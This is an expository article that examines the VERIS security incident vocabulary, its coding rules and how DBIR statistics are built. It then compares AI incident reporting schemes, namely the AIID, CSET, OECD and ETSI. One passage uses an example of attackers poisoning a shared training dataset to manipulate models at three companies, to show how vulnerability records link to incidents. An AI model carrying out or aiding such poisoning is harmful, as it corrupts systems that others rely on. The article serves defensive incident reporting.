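# The VERIS incident vocabulary as a template for AI incident reporting

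## What is VERIS, and how does it describe an incident?

The Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) is an open scheme for describing security incidents in fixed categories. The American telecommunications company Verizon developed it and publishes it for free. An organisation that has suffered a break-in, lost a laptop or posted a letter to the wrong address can use VERIS to turn its account into a structured record of who was behind the incident, what they did, which assets it affected and how. Verizon bases its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) on such records, and the free, public VERIS Community Database (VCDB) holds records of publicly reported incidents.

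People who track AI harms work mostly from news stories and free-text reports, which they must sort into common categories before they can count incidents. Security teams had the same problem, and they have used VERIS to sort their own incidents for more than a decade. That makes it an obvious candidate for a template for AI incident reporting.

### Origin and versions

Security teams tend to write incidents up as prose. The getting-started guide to VERIS is written for organisations that keep their records in help-desk tickets or free-text Word documents. A narrative is good enough for the people who handled the incident, but a manager with three hundred of them cannot tell how many incidents began with a phishing email unless someone rereads them all. Comparing incidents between organisations is harder still. Earlier efforts to pool incident data had mostly been disappointing, and in the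 overview of VERIS, Verizon's team partly blamed the lack of a commonly accepted taxonomy. Some projects stalled over what to measure, and others gathered data under incompatible classifications, which made it of little use.

The DBIR combines data from many contributors, and Verizon developed VERIS in 2010 to get all of that data into one format, according to its *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe*. The letters originally stood for "Verizon Enterprise Risk and Incident Sharing". Verizon later dropped its own name from the title, explaining in *Announcing veriscommunity.net* (2017) that it had "raised some eyebrows" and perhaps put adopters off. The name had changed by 2013, when Kerner used the new one in *Verizon's VERIS Framework for Studying Breaches*. Chris Porter of Verizon told Kerner that VERIS had finally reached "a stable state", and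 the company had by then put the schema on the code-sharing site GitHub for anyone to download.

The current version of VERIS is probably 1.4.0, though a later minor release is possible. An entry in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's online catalogue, *value_chain.development.variety.Other*, uses VERIS 1.4.0 and links it to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques from the American non-profit MITRE. In August 2026 the front page of Verizon's GitHub repository still listed version 1.3.2, with 1.4 as a plan. That page is out of date, since the schema file for the community database, *vcdb-merged.json*, had reached 1.3.6 by May 2024.

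### What counts as an incident

Verizon's *2020 Data Breach Investigations Report* defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data, rather than one in which data was only potentially exposed. An attack that only knocks a website offline for a day is therefore an incident but not a breach.

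A record also has a status field, whose permitted values in *vcdb-merged.json* are "Confirmed", "Suspected", "Near miss" and "False positive". An organisation can therefore record a near miss, even though a near miss compromises nothing and so falls outside Verizon's definition of an incident.

### The four A's

The core of a VERIS record is the four A's: actor, action, asset and attribute. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology* explains them as four questions: whose actions affected the asset, what those actions were, which assets they affected, and how the assets were affected. The answers come from enumerations, which are closed lists of permitted values. An incident can have several values under each A.

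An **actor** is someone or something that caused the incident or contributed to it. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* divides actors into three categories. External actors come from outside the organisation and its network of partners, and include criminal groups, lone hackers, governments and former employees. Internal actors are the organisation's own people, including contractors and interns. Partners are third parties with a business relationship to the organisation, such as suppliers and hosting providers. The categories reflect different levels of trust, since an organisation trusts its insiders, trusts its partners to some extent, and typically does not trust outsiders.

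Verizon's external category also includes acts of God, "Mother Nature" and random chance, because every VERIS record needs an actor. When a flood destroys a server room, for example, nature is recorded as an external actor.

*Threat Actors* (2014), a page of the VERIS project's wiki, excludes from the actor field anyone whose only part in a breach was a contributory error. If an employee accidentally misconfigures an application and an outside attacker later breaks in through the gap, only the attacker is an actor. An employee who made the breach easier by breaking policy does count. The rule fits poorly with the page's general definition, which allows an actor's part to be both unintentional and contributory. In practice, it limits the actor field to those who brought the incident about. Verizon treats partners similarly, so a supplier is not an actor if an attacker merely passes through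 its systems.

**Actions** are what the actors did, and they fall into seven categories. The definitions below condense those in VERIS's *Threat Actions*, except the one for social actions, which follows the wording of the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), an official adopter's guideline.

| Action | What it covers |
|---|---|
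| Malware | Malicious software that alters a device's state or function without the owner's informed consent |
| Hacking | Deliberate attempts to reach or harm information assets without authority, by getting round logical security controls |
| Social | Deception, manipulation or intimidation of the people who use information assets |
| Misuse | Use of entrusted resources or privileges for something other than their intended purpose |
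| Physical | Deliberate human acts that involve proximity, possession or force, such as theft and sabotage |
| Error | Things that people do, or fail to do, incorrectly or inadvertently |
| Environmental | Natural events such as floods, and local hazards such as power failures and leaking pipes |

Hacking and misuse can have identical results, but they differ in how the actor got access. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's file with her own login commits misuse, while a stranger who does it with her stolen password is hacking. Malware is what a program does, whereas hacking is what a person does at a keyboard. Error covers slips, misconfigurations, programming mistakes and malfunctions, but not a deliberate choice or a default setting that later proves unwise.

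**Asset.** The getting-started guide to VERIS has six asset categories: servers, network devices, end-user devices such as laptops, terminals such as cash machines, media, and people. A person counts as an asset when, for instance, an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password. Media means paper documents and storage media. The Queensland Government's guideline, which openly adapts VERIS to local needs, instead uses "media" for digital content such as videos, source code and websites. A count of "media" incidents in Queensland would therefore not be comparable with counts elsewhere, even though the label is the same.

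**Attribute.** Attributes describe how the incident affected the asset. Most security textbooks have three: confidentiality, integrity and availability. VERIS's *Security Attributes* pairs each with a companion, following a six-part model by the security researcher Donn Parker:

- Confidentiality goes with possession. The organisation loses confidentiality when an unauthorised person sees the data, and possession when it no longer has exclusive control of the asset, whether or not anyone has looked.
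- Integrity goes with authenticity. An unauthorised change damages integrity, and misrepresentation damages authenticity.
- Availability goes with utility. Deleted files are unavailable; files that someone has scrambled are still there but useless.

VERIS records finer values within these categories. A *variety* is the specific kind of actor, action or asset. A *vector* is the route an action took, such as an email attachment or a removable drive for malware. For errors, the vector is instead the reason for the mistake, such as carelessness or an inadequate process. A *motive* belongs to the actor, with values such as "Financial" and "Convenience". The lists of values can be long. For example, *vcdb-merged.json* has 53 named varieties of hacking, plus "Other" and "Unknown".

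The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also describes an axis outside the four A's, called the value chain. It covers what attackers need besides the attack, such as software they must develop beforehand or a way to turn stolen goods into cash.

### The rest of the record

Four more blocks describe the incident's context. The *victim* block describes the affected organisation but does not have to name it. Its required fields in *vcdb-merged.json* are country, industry, number of employees and, for public bodies, level of government. The *timeline* block records the date of the incident, though only the year is required. It can also record the time from the first action to the first compromise, from compromise to the first known removal of data, from compromise to discovery, and from discovery to containment.

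*Discovery* records how the incident came to light, and the right value is not always obvious. VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* describes a case from January 2014 in which an antivirus company's customer had let its antivirus software go out of date. The antivirus company spotted malicious activity on the customer's network by other means and told the customer. Verizon's analysts rejected "antivirus" because the detection was not internal, and "unrelated party" because the two firms did business together. They chose external monitoring service, although the customer had never paid for one.

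*Impact* covers the cost of the incident. In an invented example from the VERIS guide, a billing employee steals customers' identities, and the record lists $14,121 for a forensic investigation and $8,000 for a law firm. Organisations can also add their own private fields under the heading "plus" and remove them before sharing the record.

According to the VERIS schema documentation, Verizon's team aimed to balance usefulness and completeness. The team deliberately left out most details that would interest a researcher but that a security manager couldn't act on.

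The smallest valid VERIS record has nine fields. Four hold real values: an identifier, the schema version, the year and the status "Confirmed". The other five (actor, action, asset, attribute and discovery method) can all read "Unknown". A reader of such a record learns only that a security incident happened in, say, 2017. The minimum is deliberately low so that an organisation can start with what it has and add detail later.

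### A stolen laptop, field by field

In one official VERIS example, a thief breaks into an employee's car and takes a company laptop from the back seat. The laptop has a password and full disk encryption. In a companion example, the employee loses the same laptop.

| Field | Stolen | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | External | Internal |
| Actor variety | Unaffiliated | End-user |
| Motive | Financial | Not applicable |
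| Action | Physical | Error |
| Action variety | Theft | Loss |
| Vector | Disabled controls | Carelessness |
| Location | Personal vehicle | No entry |
| Asset | Laptop | Laptop |
| Attributes | Confidentiality, availability | Confidentiality, availability |
| Data disclosure | No | No |

All the details of the actor and the action change, while those of the asset and the damage stay the same. "Disabled controls" refers to the smashed car window. If the thief had picked the lock instead, the vector would be "Bypassed controls".

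The last two rows combine a loss of confidentiality with no disclosure of data, which is possible because VERIS pairs confidentiality with possession. The company no longer controls the laptop, which is enough for the confidentiality attribute, but the laptop is encrypted, so probably nobody has read what is on it. Either version is therefore an incident and not a breach. Without encryption, the disclosure value would be "Potentially", and it would change to "Yes" if the data turned up on the web. The record also includes availability because the company has lost the use of a machine. Coders very often forget this attribute, according to the guidance.

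The machine-readable records that accompany the two examples do not match the text. They describe an unencrypted laptop holding 16 personal records and give the disclosure value as "Potentially". The codings in the text and in the records are each correct for the laptop they describe, but a newcomer who copied the sample file for an encrypted device would enter the wrong disclosure value.

Often nobody knows whether a missing laptop was stolen or lost. VERIS guidance is to code it as lost unless there is good reason to suspect theft, because past data show that loss is far more common. This is sensible for a single case, but across a whole dataset the "Loss" category will include an unknown number of thefts. Counting uncertain cases as losses also helps to keep loss more common in the data, which is the reason given for the rule.

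### The grid, and the missing order of events

Verizon lays out the four A's as a grid in which each cell is one combination of actor, action, asset and attribute. The VERIS documentation of the grid lists three actors, seven actions, five assets and three attributes, which makes 315 cells. However, the getting-started guide lists six asset categories, which would make 378.

Cell number 1 combines an external actor, malware, a server and confidentiality. It means only that all four elements occurred somewhere in the same incident, not necessarily that an outsider used malware to steal data from a server. This is why the grid contains a cell for malware and people, although malware cannot infect a person.

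An invented espionage case in the guide to VERIS shows the difference. An outsider sends a phishing message to an employee, who opens the attachment. The attachment installs malware that captures the employee's password. The attacker uses the password to log into a server, creates a backdoor and takes sensitive documents out through it. The coded record has one actor category (external), three actions (social, malware and hacking), three assets (people, user devices and servers) and two attributes (confidentiality and integrity). The incident therefore fills 1 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells on the grid. Some of these cells match a step in the attack, such as malware on a user device, but others, such as the one for malware, people and integrity, match no step.

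The coded fields do not record the order of the actions. Frank's mistake came first and made the rest possible, but the record lists "social" as one of three actions, with nothing to mark it as the first. The timeline block measures only the time between milestones such as compromise and discovery. An analyst can count how many incidents involved both phishing and hacking, but cannot tell from those fields how often the phishing led to the hacking.

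Verizon has long known about this gap. The VERIS grid documentation mentions "event modeling", in which an analyst breaks an incident into a chain of distinct events, each with its own four A's. It describes the process as non-trivial and more than most incident reporting needs, and leaves examples and guidelines for later. Verizon's repository lists sequencing as the main feature under consideration for version 2.0, which would let a record capture the order of the four A's, the timeline and the discovery. The repository still described this as a proposal in August 2026, and there is no public sign that Verizon has released version 2.0. For now, the order of events is recorded mainly in the free-text summary. The schema's instructions ask coders to make this summary detailed enough that someone else could code the incident from it.

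## How do VERIS records become statistics?

VERIS records feed two public sources, the *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) and the VERIS Community Database (VCDB). Verizon produces the DBIR's aggregate figures by pooling anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon's staff and volunteers build the VCDB by coding incidents that are already public, and anyone can download the individual records. The 2026 DBIR lists the VCDB among its contributors, so the two sources overlap.

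### The community database

Verizon launched the VCDB in 2013 with more than 1,200 incidents. It said in its announcement that it aimed to collect all publicly disclosed data breaches. The first batch came from the US Department of Health and Human Services, state attorneys general, media reports and press releases. Nearly half came from the health department, and Verizon warned that this biased the data towards healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VERIS*.

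*When to Invest in Security?* (2017) examined the database when it had 5,856 reports, and it had more than 8,000 by the time of *Resolving the cybersecurity Data Sharing Paradox to scale up cybersecurity* (2020). It is harder to tell how large it is now or when Verizon last updated it. The newest packaged release that Verizon lists on GitHub dates from 2014, and the statistics on the project's front page stop in January 2018. But Verizon kept adding records long after that. *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) used 859 malware, hacking and social-engineering incidents from 2022 and 2023 alone. It is unclear whether the database has anything from 2024 or later.

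The VCDB is only a sample of public breaches. As of July 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breaches* listed 39,036 separate breaches from official notifications in the United States alone, several times the VCDB's 2020 total.

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose an incident by opening an "issue", a ticket on the project's page. Verizon chooses most cases at random from these tickets, with a preference for the past year. It also deliberately selects healthcare cases and some "priority" incidents, and marks them so that analysts can correct for the selection. Verizon's *The VERIS Community Database*, the project's front page, gives yearly counts of issues for this purpose. In 2016, for example, 516 of 1,996 issues were healthcare cases, or about 26%. If coders had worked through all 516 and only half of the rest, healthcare would make up 41% of the coded records, and an analyst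 would have to weight it back down to 26%. The published counts end in January 2018, so analysts can't use them to correct later years.

To code an incident, a volunteer claims its ticket, reads the public sources and fills in an online form. Verizon reviews newcomers' work and runs validation rules when it exports the records in batches. Chris Porter of Verizon told Kerner in 2013 that this work needed human analysts because public accounts of breaches use terms differently.

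Verizon's coding guide ranks correctness as the most important quality of a record, followed by consistency and then completeness. Consistency means that every lost laptop should be coded the same way, and that a record should not contradict itself. For instance, a record that lists malware as an action should also list integrity as an affected attribute. Completeness comes last because reading dozens of articles for one more detail is often not worth the time.

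The preference for consistency leads to some odd rules. If an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a single password, the coder must set data disclosure to "Yes", even if the attacker took nothing else. According to the guide, this "seems a bit weird", but the rule spares coders a judgement call. It also affects the statistics, because the incident then counts as a breach.

*Resolving the cybersecurity Data Sharing Paradox to scale up cybersecurity* criticises the result because Verizon's own team and a few partners had supplied most of the data, and only a fraction of the records made full use of the technical fields. Some of the missing technical detail is probably unavoidable, since a press release about a breach rarely explains how the attacker got in. The public AI Incident Database also relies mostly on news reports.

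### From case file to DBIR record

The 2026 DBIR covers incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. A record can enter the dataset in three ways:

- Verizon's investigators record their own paid forensic cases in a VERIS web application.
- A partner codes its cases directly in VERIS.
- Verizon converts a partner's existing records from another format.

Conversion lets partners keep their own files the way they already do. Verizon tells all contributors to leave out anything that could identify a victim.

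Software then puts every record into the same format, fills in missing enumerations and validates it. Verizon's published validation script tests a record against the schema and additional rules, and other scripts update records from older versions of VERIS. The DBIR team discusses the results with the partners, cleans the data and runs the analysis again. The process runs every night for roughly two months.

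A valid record must still pass a quality filter. It must describe a confirmed loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which rules out near misses. It needs at least seven enumerations, such as the variety of actor or the kind of integrity loss, across 34 fields. Verizon waives this requirement for confirmed data breaches and for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails. At least one category of action must also be known, so the smallest valid VERIS record, with "Unknown" for all four A's, would be excluded. Verizon also leaves out attacks on private individuals unless an organisation suffered a loss too.

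The exception for breaches raises the share of breaches in the dataset. A confirmed breach with three known details can pass, while an incident with the same three details and no confirmed disclosure normally fails. About 70% of the incidents in the 2026 dataset are breaches, but this does not mean that 70% of all security incidents end in a breach.

The 2026 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents from 145 countries, including more than 22,000 breaches. The 2025 edition covered 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches. The number of breaches rose by about 80% in a year, but much of the increase may come from how Verizon collected the data. The company had added contributors and begun to collect far more data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups, which lock or steal data and demand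 payment.

### Counting rules

An incident can have several values in the same field, so percentages can add up to more than 100. The DBIR's example is five botnet breaches, in which attackers used networks of hijacked computers. In each breach they used phishing, installed software that records keystrokes, and logged in with stolen passwords:

| Action | Breaches with this action | Share of the five breaches |
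|---|---|---|
| Social | 5 | 100% |
| Malware | 5 | 100% |
| Hacking | 5 | 100% |

The shares add up to 300% across the same five cases. A reader who treated them as parts of a whole would wrongly conclude that phishing accounted for a third of the cases. The categories in the headline figures can overlap too. In the 2026 edition, ransomware was present in 48% of breaches, and third parties such as suppliers were involved in 48%. From these two figures alone, anywhere from 0% to 48% of breaches could have involved both.

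Verizon treats "Unknown" as unmeasured and leaves it out of the sample. "Other" stays in, because it means the analyst knew the value but VERIS had no name for it. Suppose that, of 100 breaches, 30 began with phishing, 24 with another named action, 6 with an action coded "Other" and 40 with an unknown action. Phishing's share is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Including the unknown cases would lower it to 30%, but would treat all of them as something other than phishing. Leaving them out is more sensible, but the 50% describes all 100 breaches only if the unknown cases resemble the known ones. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If "Other" were left out as well, phishing would rise to 56%, and analysts would miss a sign that the vocabulary lacks a category.

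Verizon does not analyse samples of fewer than five cases. For samples of five to 29, it gives no counts or percentages, though it may give a range or say that one value is larger than another. These rules prevent a result such as "three of four hospitals" from being reported as "75% of the healthcare sector".

Trends also depend on which categories Verizon tracks. Abuse of stolen credentials, such as passwords, fell from 22% of known starting points for breaches in the 2025 edition to 13% in 2026. But in 2026 Verizon added pretexting as a starting point, where an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often over the phone. Some of these cases overlap with credential abuse. Without the addition, the figure would have been 16%, so a third of the apparent fall came from the new category. When Verizon counted credential abuse at any point in a breach, rather than only at the start,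 the share was 39%. All these figures exclude breaches caused by error or misuse.

### Why 48% is not a risk

In an appendix to the 2026 DBIR, cyber risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading the 48% ransomware figure as an organisation's chance of being hit. The figure is the share of breaches in the dataset that involved ransomware. For a breach to be included, an attack had to succeed, someone had to notice it, a contributor had to learn of it, and the record had to pass the quality filter.

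To get from this share to a risk, an organisation would also need to know how likely it is to be breached at all:

chance of a ransomware breach = chance of any breach × share of breaches that involve ransomware

If 2% of similar organisations suffered a breach each year, and the DBIR's 48% ransomware share held for them, their annual risk of a ransomware breach would be 0.02 × 0.48, or about 1%. If 20% were breached, the risk would be almost 10%. The DBIR cannot provide the breach rate because it has no count of the organisations that were not breached. The ransomware share can also rise while the risk stays the same. If ransomware causes 48 of 100 breaches one year, and the next year it again causes 48 while other breaches fall from 52 to 26, its share rises to 65%.

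Martin-Vegue suggests using the figures as a baseline and adjusting it with local evidence. In his example, a hospital reads that phishing often leads to stolen passwords in healthcare breaches. Attackers have successfully phished the hospital twice in eighteen months, and 28% of its staff clicked in a simulated attack, so it should assume it is more vulnerable than the baseline and treat phishing as a priority. This seems a reasonable use of the data, because the DBIR can help the hospital rank the ways a breach might happen, even though it doesn't show how likely a breach is.

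### Bias and outside criticism

Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for breaches and 0.7 for incidents. These margins cover only chance variation in the sample. A larger sample narrows them but doesn't correct any bias in which breaches get into it.

Verizon calls its data a convenience sample and does not claim that the findings represent all breaches. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included than classified ones, and ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are plentiful. The contributors also change from year to year. Verizon also warns of confirmation bias because it explores the whole dataset for patterns and has no separate data on which to test them.

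A change in collection method can shift the statistics, as it did in a similar database. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn (2026) report in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* that they added a news-monitoring service in over 65 languages in 2025. The American share of recorded events fell from 48.8% for 2014–2024 to 36.9% from 2025 on. They think the likely reason is better global coverage rather than a real change in attacks, and they mark the change of method in the data so that analysts can allow for it.

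The DBIR drew sharp outside criticism in 2016, when its list of the ten most exploited software vulnerabilities included FREAK, a flaw in the encryption of web connections. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *The DBIR's 'Forest' of Exploit Signatures* (2016), replied that no experienced practitioner believed attackers widely exploited FREAK. Jericho (2016), in *A Note on the Verizon DBIR 2016 Vulnerabilities Claims*, suspected that the list resulted from outdated detection signatures (the patterns that security products use to recognise an attack). Both criticisms concern automated detection data, which Verizon analyses separately from its VERIS-coded incidents, so they have little bearing on the coding.

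Current Analysis' *Verizon DBIR Controversy Highlights Need for Data-Driven Research Transparency* (2016) complained more broadly that Verizon changed how it gathered data every year without explaining enough for others to verify the results. The 2026 edition explains its filter and counting rules and discloses the new bulk collection. Outsiders still can't recompute the figures, because Verizon's agreements with partners and customers limit what raw data it can share. Because the records are anonymous, even Verizon's analysts cannot match a well-known breach to a record in their own dataset. Presumably this also makes it hard to notice when two contributors send in the same breach. The VCDB is easier to check, because its records name their public sources.

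### Adding technical detail through ATT&CK

VERIS describes attacks only in broad terms. To stop the next attack, a security team needs more detail about what the attacker did, but adding hundreds of techniques to VERIS would make every record harder to code. Instead, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense published links between VERIS and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue in 2021 and expanded them in 2023. The links are separate from the VERIS schema, so organisations that don't need them can ignore them.

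Suppose an analyst codes a hacking incident with the vector "Desktop sharing software", meaning the attacker got in through a tool for controlling a computer remotely. The mapping connects this value to several ATT&CK techniques, which the analyst can use to work out how to detect and block such attacks. The analyst can also start from a technique and find the matching VERIS values.

The mapping lists techniques the attacker may have used but adds no new facts about the incident. One VERIS value can match many techniques, and vice versa, so the analyst still needs evidence from the case to tell which technique the attacker used. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges that drawing the links took judgement and that others might draw them differently.

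The mapping also covers only part of VERIS. ATT&CK describes deliberate attacks on computer systems, so the mapping includes malware, hacking, social actions and misuse, but not errors such as a misdirected letter, physical actions such as the theft of a laptop, or environmental events. It also leaves out assets entirely.

Links between separate catalogues can also become outdated unless someone maintains them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mappings Explorer* lists VERIS mappings for ATT&CK versions 9.0 and 12.1, while its mappings for Amazon's cloud services go up to version 16.1.

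## What do AI incident schemas record, and did they draw on VERIS?

AI incident schemas mostly record the harm, who suffered it and which AI system was involved. None of the major schemas cites VERIS as a source. Those that cite a model from computer security usually cite Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known software flaw its own identifier. That makes CVE quite a different template from VERIS, which describes events.

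### The AI Incident Database

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection based mainly on news stories, legal allegations and other published accounts. Its editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps incidents separate from reports. A report is a published account, such as a news article, and an incident is the event it describes. If ten newspapers cover the same robotaxi crash, the AIID should have ten reports and one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. By July 2026 it had more than 1,500 entries, according to a 2026 revision of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*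 (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024). These are presumably incidents, since the number of reports had already passed 3,000 in 2024.

Paeth and colleagues, who include AIID editors, write that CVE and other reporting practices inspired the database. Like CVE, AIID gives each entry a number that everyone can use to refer to it. Incident 101, for example, is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm.

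The AIID also lets independent groups apply their own taxonomies to the same incidents. Of the two most prominent, the one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies harm. The other, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), classifies what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the failure. GMF coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage of text that led them to it, which is useful when the only evidence is a news story.

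This arrangement lets researchers ask new questions without rebuilding the database, but coding each incident takes time. In 2024 the CSET taxonomy covered 214 of the 750 incidents and GMF covered 188, so at least 46% had neither. GMF also fits some incidents badly, such as harm from a deepfake that works as its maker intended, because there is no technical failure to classify.

### CSET's harm framework

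CSET's taxonomy is one application of a more general framework, which Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed after CSET had spent a year annotating about 100 AIID incidents. An AI harm must have four elements:

1. an entity that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue
3. with a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The third element, causation, usually decides hard cases. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after maintenance. The AI system's behaviour did not cause the crash, so this was not an AI harm. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the car's AI had difficulty recognising a jaywalker as a pedestrian,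 so the death counts as an AI harm. Harm from deliberate misuse also counts, even when the system works perfectly.

Harm is either tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can verify it, as with a broken arm, lost income or a damaged car. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or psychological distress, usually can't be observed directly. One incident can involve both. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families fell into debt, which is tangible harm, and people with a second nationality faced discrimination, which is intangible.

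The framework also distinguishes a *harm event*, in which harm definitely occurred, from a *harm issue*, in which harm did not occur but reasonably could have. A *near miss* is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent and only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm.

Hoffmann and Frase left the definitions of AI and of each kind of harm open, so that other organisations could adapt the framework. For the AIID, CSET filled them in as follows:

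| Part of the framework | How the AIID taxonomy records it |
|---|---|
| Entity | Potentially identifiable for tangible harm; for intangible harm, a group with a shared characteristic is enough |
| Tangible harm | Injury or death, financial loss, and damage to objects, infrastructure or the environment, with separate levels for events, near misses and other issues |
| Intangible harm | Harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms, with no split between events and issues |
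| AI system | Machine learning and other contemporary techniques, but not rule-based or statistical algorithms |
| Context | Developer, deployer, sector, number of people injured, the system's task and inputs, and whether a human had to approve its actions, could intervene or had no part |

CSET's definition of AI excludes some serious cases. A widely used equation for kidney function included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients, but CSET does not count the result as an AI harm because a formula is not AI under its definition.

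CSET stopped separating events from issues for intangible harm because news reports rarely contain enough detail to tell them apart. Although this is a sensible response to poor sources, it means analysts can use those fields to count incidents that involved discrimination, but not incidents in which someone definitely suffered it.

### Templates for official reports

The AIID and its taxonomies were designed for researchers who read about incidents afterwards. A company that has to report its own incident knows more, and regulators can ask it for more. In January 2025 CSET published a list of components for mandatory reporting, which it also meant to inform voluntary reports and reports from the public. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, set out nine:

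- the type of event (incident or near miss)
- the type of harm
- the mechanism of harm, with technical and other factors kept apart
- severity factors, such as how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can remedy it
- technical information, in the form of standard documents about the system, model and training data
- context, such as the sector, dates, location and existing safeguards
- the people and organisations involved or affected
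- the response to the incident
- its ethical impact

For the type of harm, Dixon and Frase chose a list from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) over CSET's own division into tangible and intangible harm. The OECD list is longer, and they thought its more descriptive categories would make the totals more meaningful.

The OECD published its own reporting framework a few weeks later. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Harm includes damage to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of human rights or of certain legal protections. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI *hazard*. The word "indirectly" makes this definition broader than CSET's, which requires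 a direct link, but the two probably overlap a lot in practice because CSET also accepts harm that results from users' mistakes.

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the AIID. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 more to fill gaps. Only seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory:

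- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and its developer are all optional. A report can therefore be valid without a field that identifies the system, although the description would usually identify it. Requiring so few fields makes reporting easier for the public, but it leaves gaps in counts of incidents by system or by year.

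The OECD framework is becoming the basis for formal standards. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, has 30 fields, one for each of the OECD's 29 criteria plus a version number. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, will also specify the data elements of an AI incident report, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*. Slides from the American standards agency NIST describe a 36-element version that stays compatible with the OECD framework.

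### One red light, three labels

The schemas disagree about near misses. For example, a self-driving car might run a red light and force a pedestrian to jump clear, or it might run the light when the junction is empty.

| Scheme | Pedestrian jumps clear | Empty junction |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Probably an incident |
| CSET's harm taxonomy | Near miss | Issue, but not a near miss |
| CSET's reporting components | Near miss | Near miss |
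| OECD framework | Hazard | Hazard |

CSET's two documents differ on how to classify a car that passes a stop sign at an empty junction. Dixon and Frase give it as an example of a near miss, while Hoffmann and Frase use almost the same case to illustrate an issue with no imminent danger. The difference matters under the 2025 proposal because companies would have to report near misses but not hazards.

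Differences like this, and in how entries are collected, make totals hard to compare across databases. The OECD's monitor had more than 16,600 entries in July 2026, about eleven times as many as the AIID. The monitor covers hazards as well as incidents and follows the news in real time, so we can infer little from the gap about how much harm AI causes.

### A taxonomy for attacks on AI

*When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that security teams need details the OECD framework lacks. An attack on an AI system involves an adversary and usually a weakness that other systems may share. A report that gives only the harm and the sector won't help another company find the same weakness in its own model.

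Bieringer and colleagues designed their taxonomy for AI security incidents. They interviewed twelve specialists in mid-2024 about what a reporting scheme should contain, then compared the answers with existing databases and research. They define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to one of the harms on the OECD's list. An attack that compromises a model but causes none of those harms would fall outside this definition, whereas VERIS does not require such harm.

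The taxonomy follows CVE in treating vulnerabilities separately from incidents. Suppose attackers use the same poisoned training dataset to manipulate models at three companies. One vulnerability record describes the shared weakness and links to the three incident records. An incident can also link to several vulnerabilities.

The vulnerability record covers the model and its version, its intended use, the attack method, and where the data, model weights and code came from. The incident record covers how people were using the system at the time, who had access to what, which defences were in place, whether someone attacked on purpose, and what harm followed. It also records whether the incident could affect other AI systems.

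Some early reviewers found the taxonomy bureaucratic because it includes fields for information that reporters may not have or may not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that organisations can use a subset of the fields, but they haven't settled which should be mandatory. The taxonomy does not yet cover AI agents or the use of AI to attack others.

Bieringer and colleagues report that their proposal was selected in late 2025 as the basis for an ETSI standard. The standard is almost certainly ETSI TS 104 158, which has three parts. ETSI published the first two in March 2026, but neither cites their work. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (ETSI, 2026) specifies a directory for finding incident databases and related resources, and Part 2 follows the OECD. The taxonomy is therefore likely to be in Part 3, the "Security Container", which ETSI does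 not seem to have published yet.

### Do coders agree?

An editor has to decide whether something counts as an incident before anyone can code it. Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID's incidents and the two taxonomies for cases that did not fit the rules easily, and grouped the difficulties into four themes.

- **Time.** Nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the Dutch benefits system, or when the harm to families ended. Disinformation campaigns may still be going on when an editor records them.
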